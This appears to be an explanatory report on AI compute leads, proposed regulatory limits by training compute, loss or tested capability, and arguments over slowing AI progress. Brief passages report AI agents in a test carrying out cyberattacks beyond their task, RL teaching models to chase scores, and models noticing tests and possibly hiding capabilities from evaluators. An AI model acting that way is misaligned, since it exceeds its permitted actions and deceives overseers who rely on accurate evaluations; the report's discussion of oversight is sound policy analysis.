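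| 2% and 1% | 67% and 82% | 34 and 69 steps |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 96% and 98% | 346 and 693 steps |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | 99.6% and 99.8% | 3,465 and 6,931 steps |

People who only need 20-step tasks will soon see no reason to pay for the leader's model, but its advantage will matter as much as ever to those who want to hand over whole projects. However, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, according to Fogelson and colleagues. By the same scaling law, a tenfold lead cuts errors by 30% and lets a model complete tasks that are 43% longer. This calculation covers only pretraining, and a rival with better RL could easily make up the difference.

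Fogelson and colleagues mention a third possibility, that some rewards depend only on rank, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The leader can keep winning these rewards even when the gap is tiny. This possibility fits the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic better.

Both papers describe the long run, so they can't be used to predict who will lead next spring, but they do help in judging how durable an investment in compute is. A company that sells routine work should expect cheap models to erode its advantage, while one that sells very long or difficult work may keep it. The same distinction applies to export controls on chips. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where performance has an upper limit, the controls only delay a rival.

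### Three ways to set a limit

#### By training compute

A law can require developers to report and test any model whose training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP, without capping the model's size. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish considers the usual threshold of 1e26 FLOP too high, since most of the Claude models from 2026 fall below it. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. In that incident, AI agents in an OpenAI test carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task.

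Since June, Anthropic has recommended 1e25 instead, which McCandlish expects to affect Claude more than most rivals' models. But any fixed line becomes outdated as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, developers will need only a tenth of the compute for the same result after 25 months, or after 15 months if it grows sixfold. Lowering the line tenfold therefore delays the problem by only one or two years.

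The lower threshold also covers old models, since GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP in 2023. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic's proposal would therefore cover only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wants to review the criteria every year and eventually switch to thresholds based on capability.

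#### By loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to exceed a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The advantage over a compute limit is that these limits would also account for improvements in training methods.

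Pachocki didn't name a first limit. He expects major new abilities to begin at a loss of 0.70. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would get there from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss in about five months, so the companies would have to agree quickly.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that a loss limit would miss the gains from RL, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. IT之家 also reports the argument that developers who couldn't improve pretraining would rely more on RL, and that flawed RL tasks can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's automated tests also found less misaligned behavior in its larger models, scoring Haiku 5.5 at 3.19 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan cautions that this is hard to interpret because models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

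Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, still considers loss a natural measure for setting limits. Kaplan's objection applies most strongly to using loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements".

#### By tested capability

Kaplan would rather limit what finished models can do. He favors combining broad benchmarks such as ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and independent auditors inside the companies. He also wants developers to wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

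Testing a model's abilities comes closest to measuring what people are worried about, but a developer can only do it after training the model. By then the company has spent the money and has a strong reason to use the model. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, which is one of Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss. A numerical limit would be imprecise, because an error of two or three ECI points corresponds to about two months of progress. A model that notices the test could add to the error by hiding what it can do.

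Capability limits seem the best of the three for deciding whether a company may release or keep using a particular model. But compute has the practical advantage that a regulator can know it before training starts. A regulator could use a compute threshold to decide whose models must be tested, then base further decisions on the results.

### The case against slowing down

Much of the opposition to slowing AI progress comes from the worry that American companies would lose their lead while Chinese ones kept going. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei first called for slower progress in September, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

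ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would reduce the American lead less than most people expect. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by about three months. Holding back releases could shorten it even less, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. If distillation and similar methods save them six months, a six-month delay in American releases might leave the real gap about the same. That conclusion relies on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese labs copy. It also depends on whether the lead is measured by the models companies have internally or by those American customers can use, since customers would have to wait for a delayed model.

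Delay also has drawbacks at home. Sriram Krishnan, then a departing White House adviser, warned in July that holding back the best models for several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. GPT-5.6 had just been delayed this way, and thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, called it annoying but not a big deal. A delay of years would be more serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei himself writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so slower progress could mean more deaths.

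Other critics don't trust the people who would set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that leading companies would write rules that suit them and keep newcomers out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who enforce those rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want the company that is winning it to set the pace for everyone. These critics object to particular rules more than to a slower pace, and independent regulators could address some of their objections.

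The most basic question is whether the extra time would make AI safer. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because safety researchers learn something useful every month. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only add months of living with dangerous systems, and even the common rule would favor speed. Amodei believes there is plenty to learn. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.
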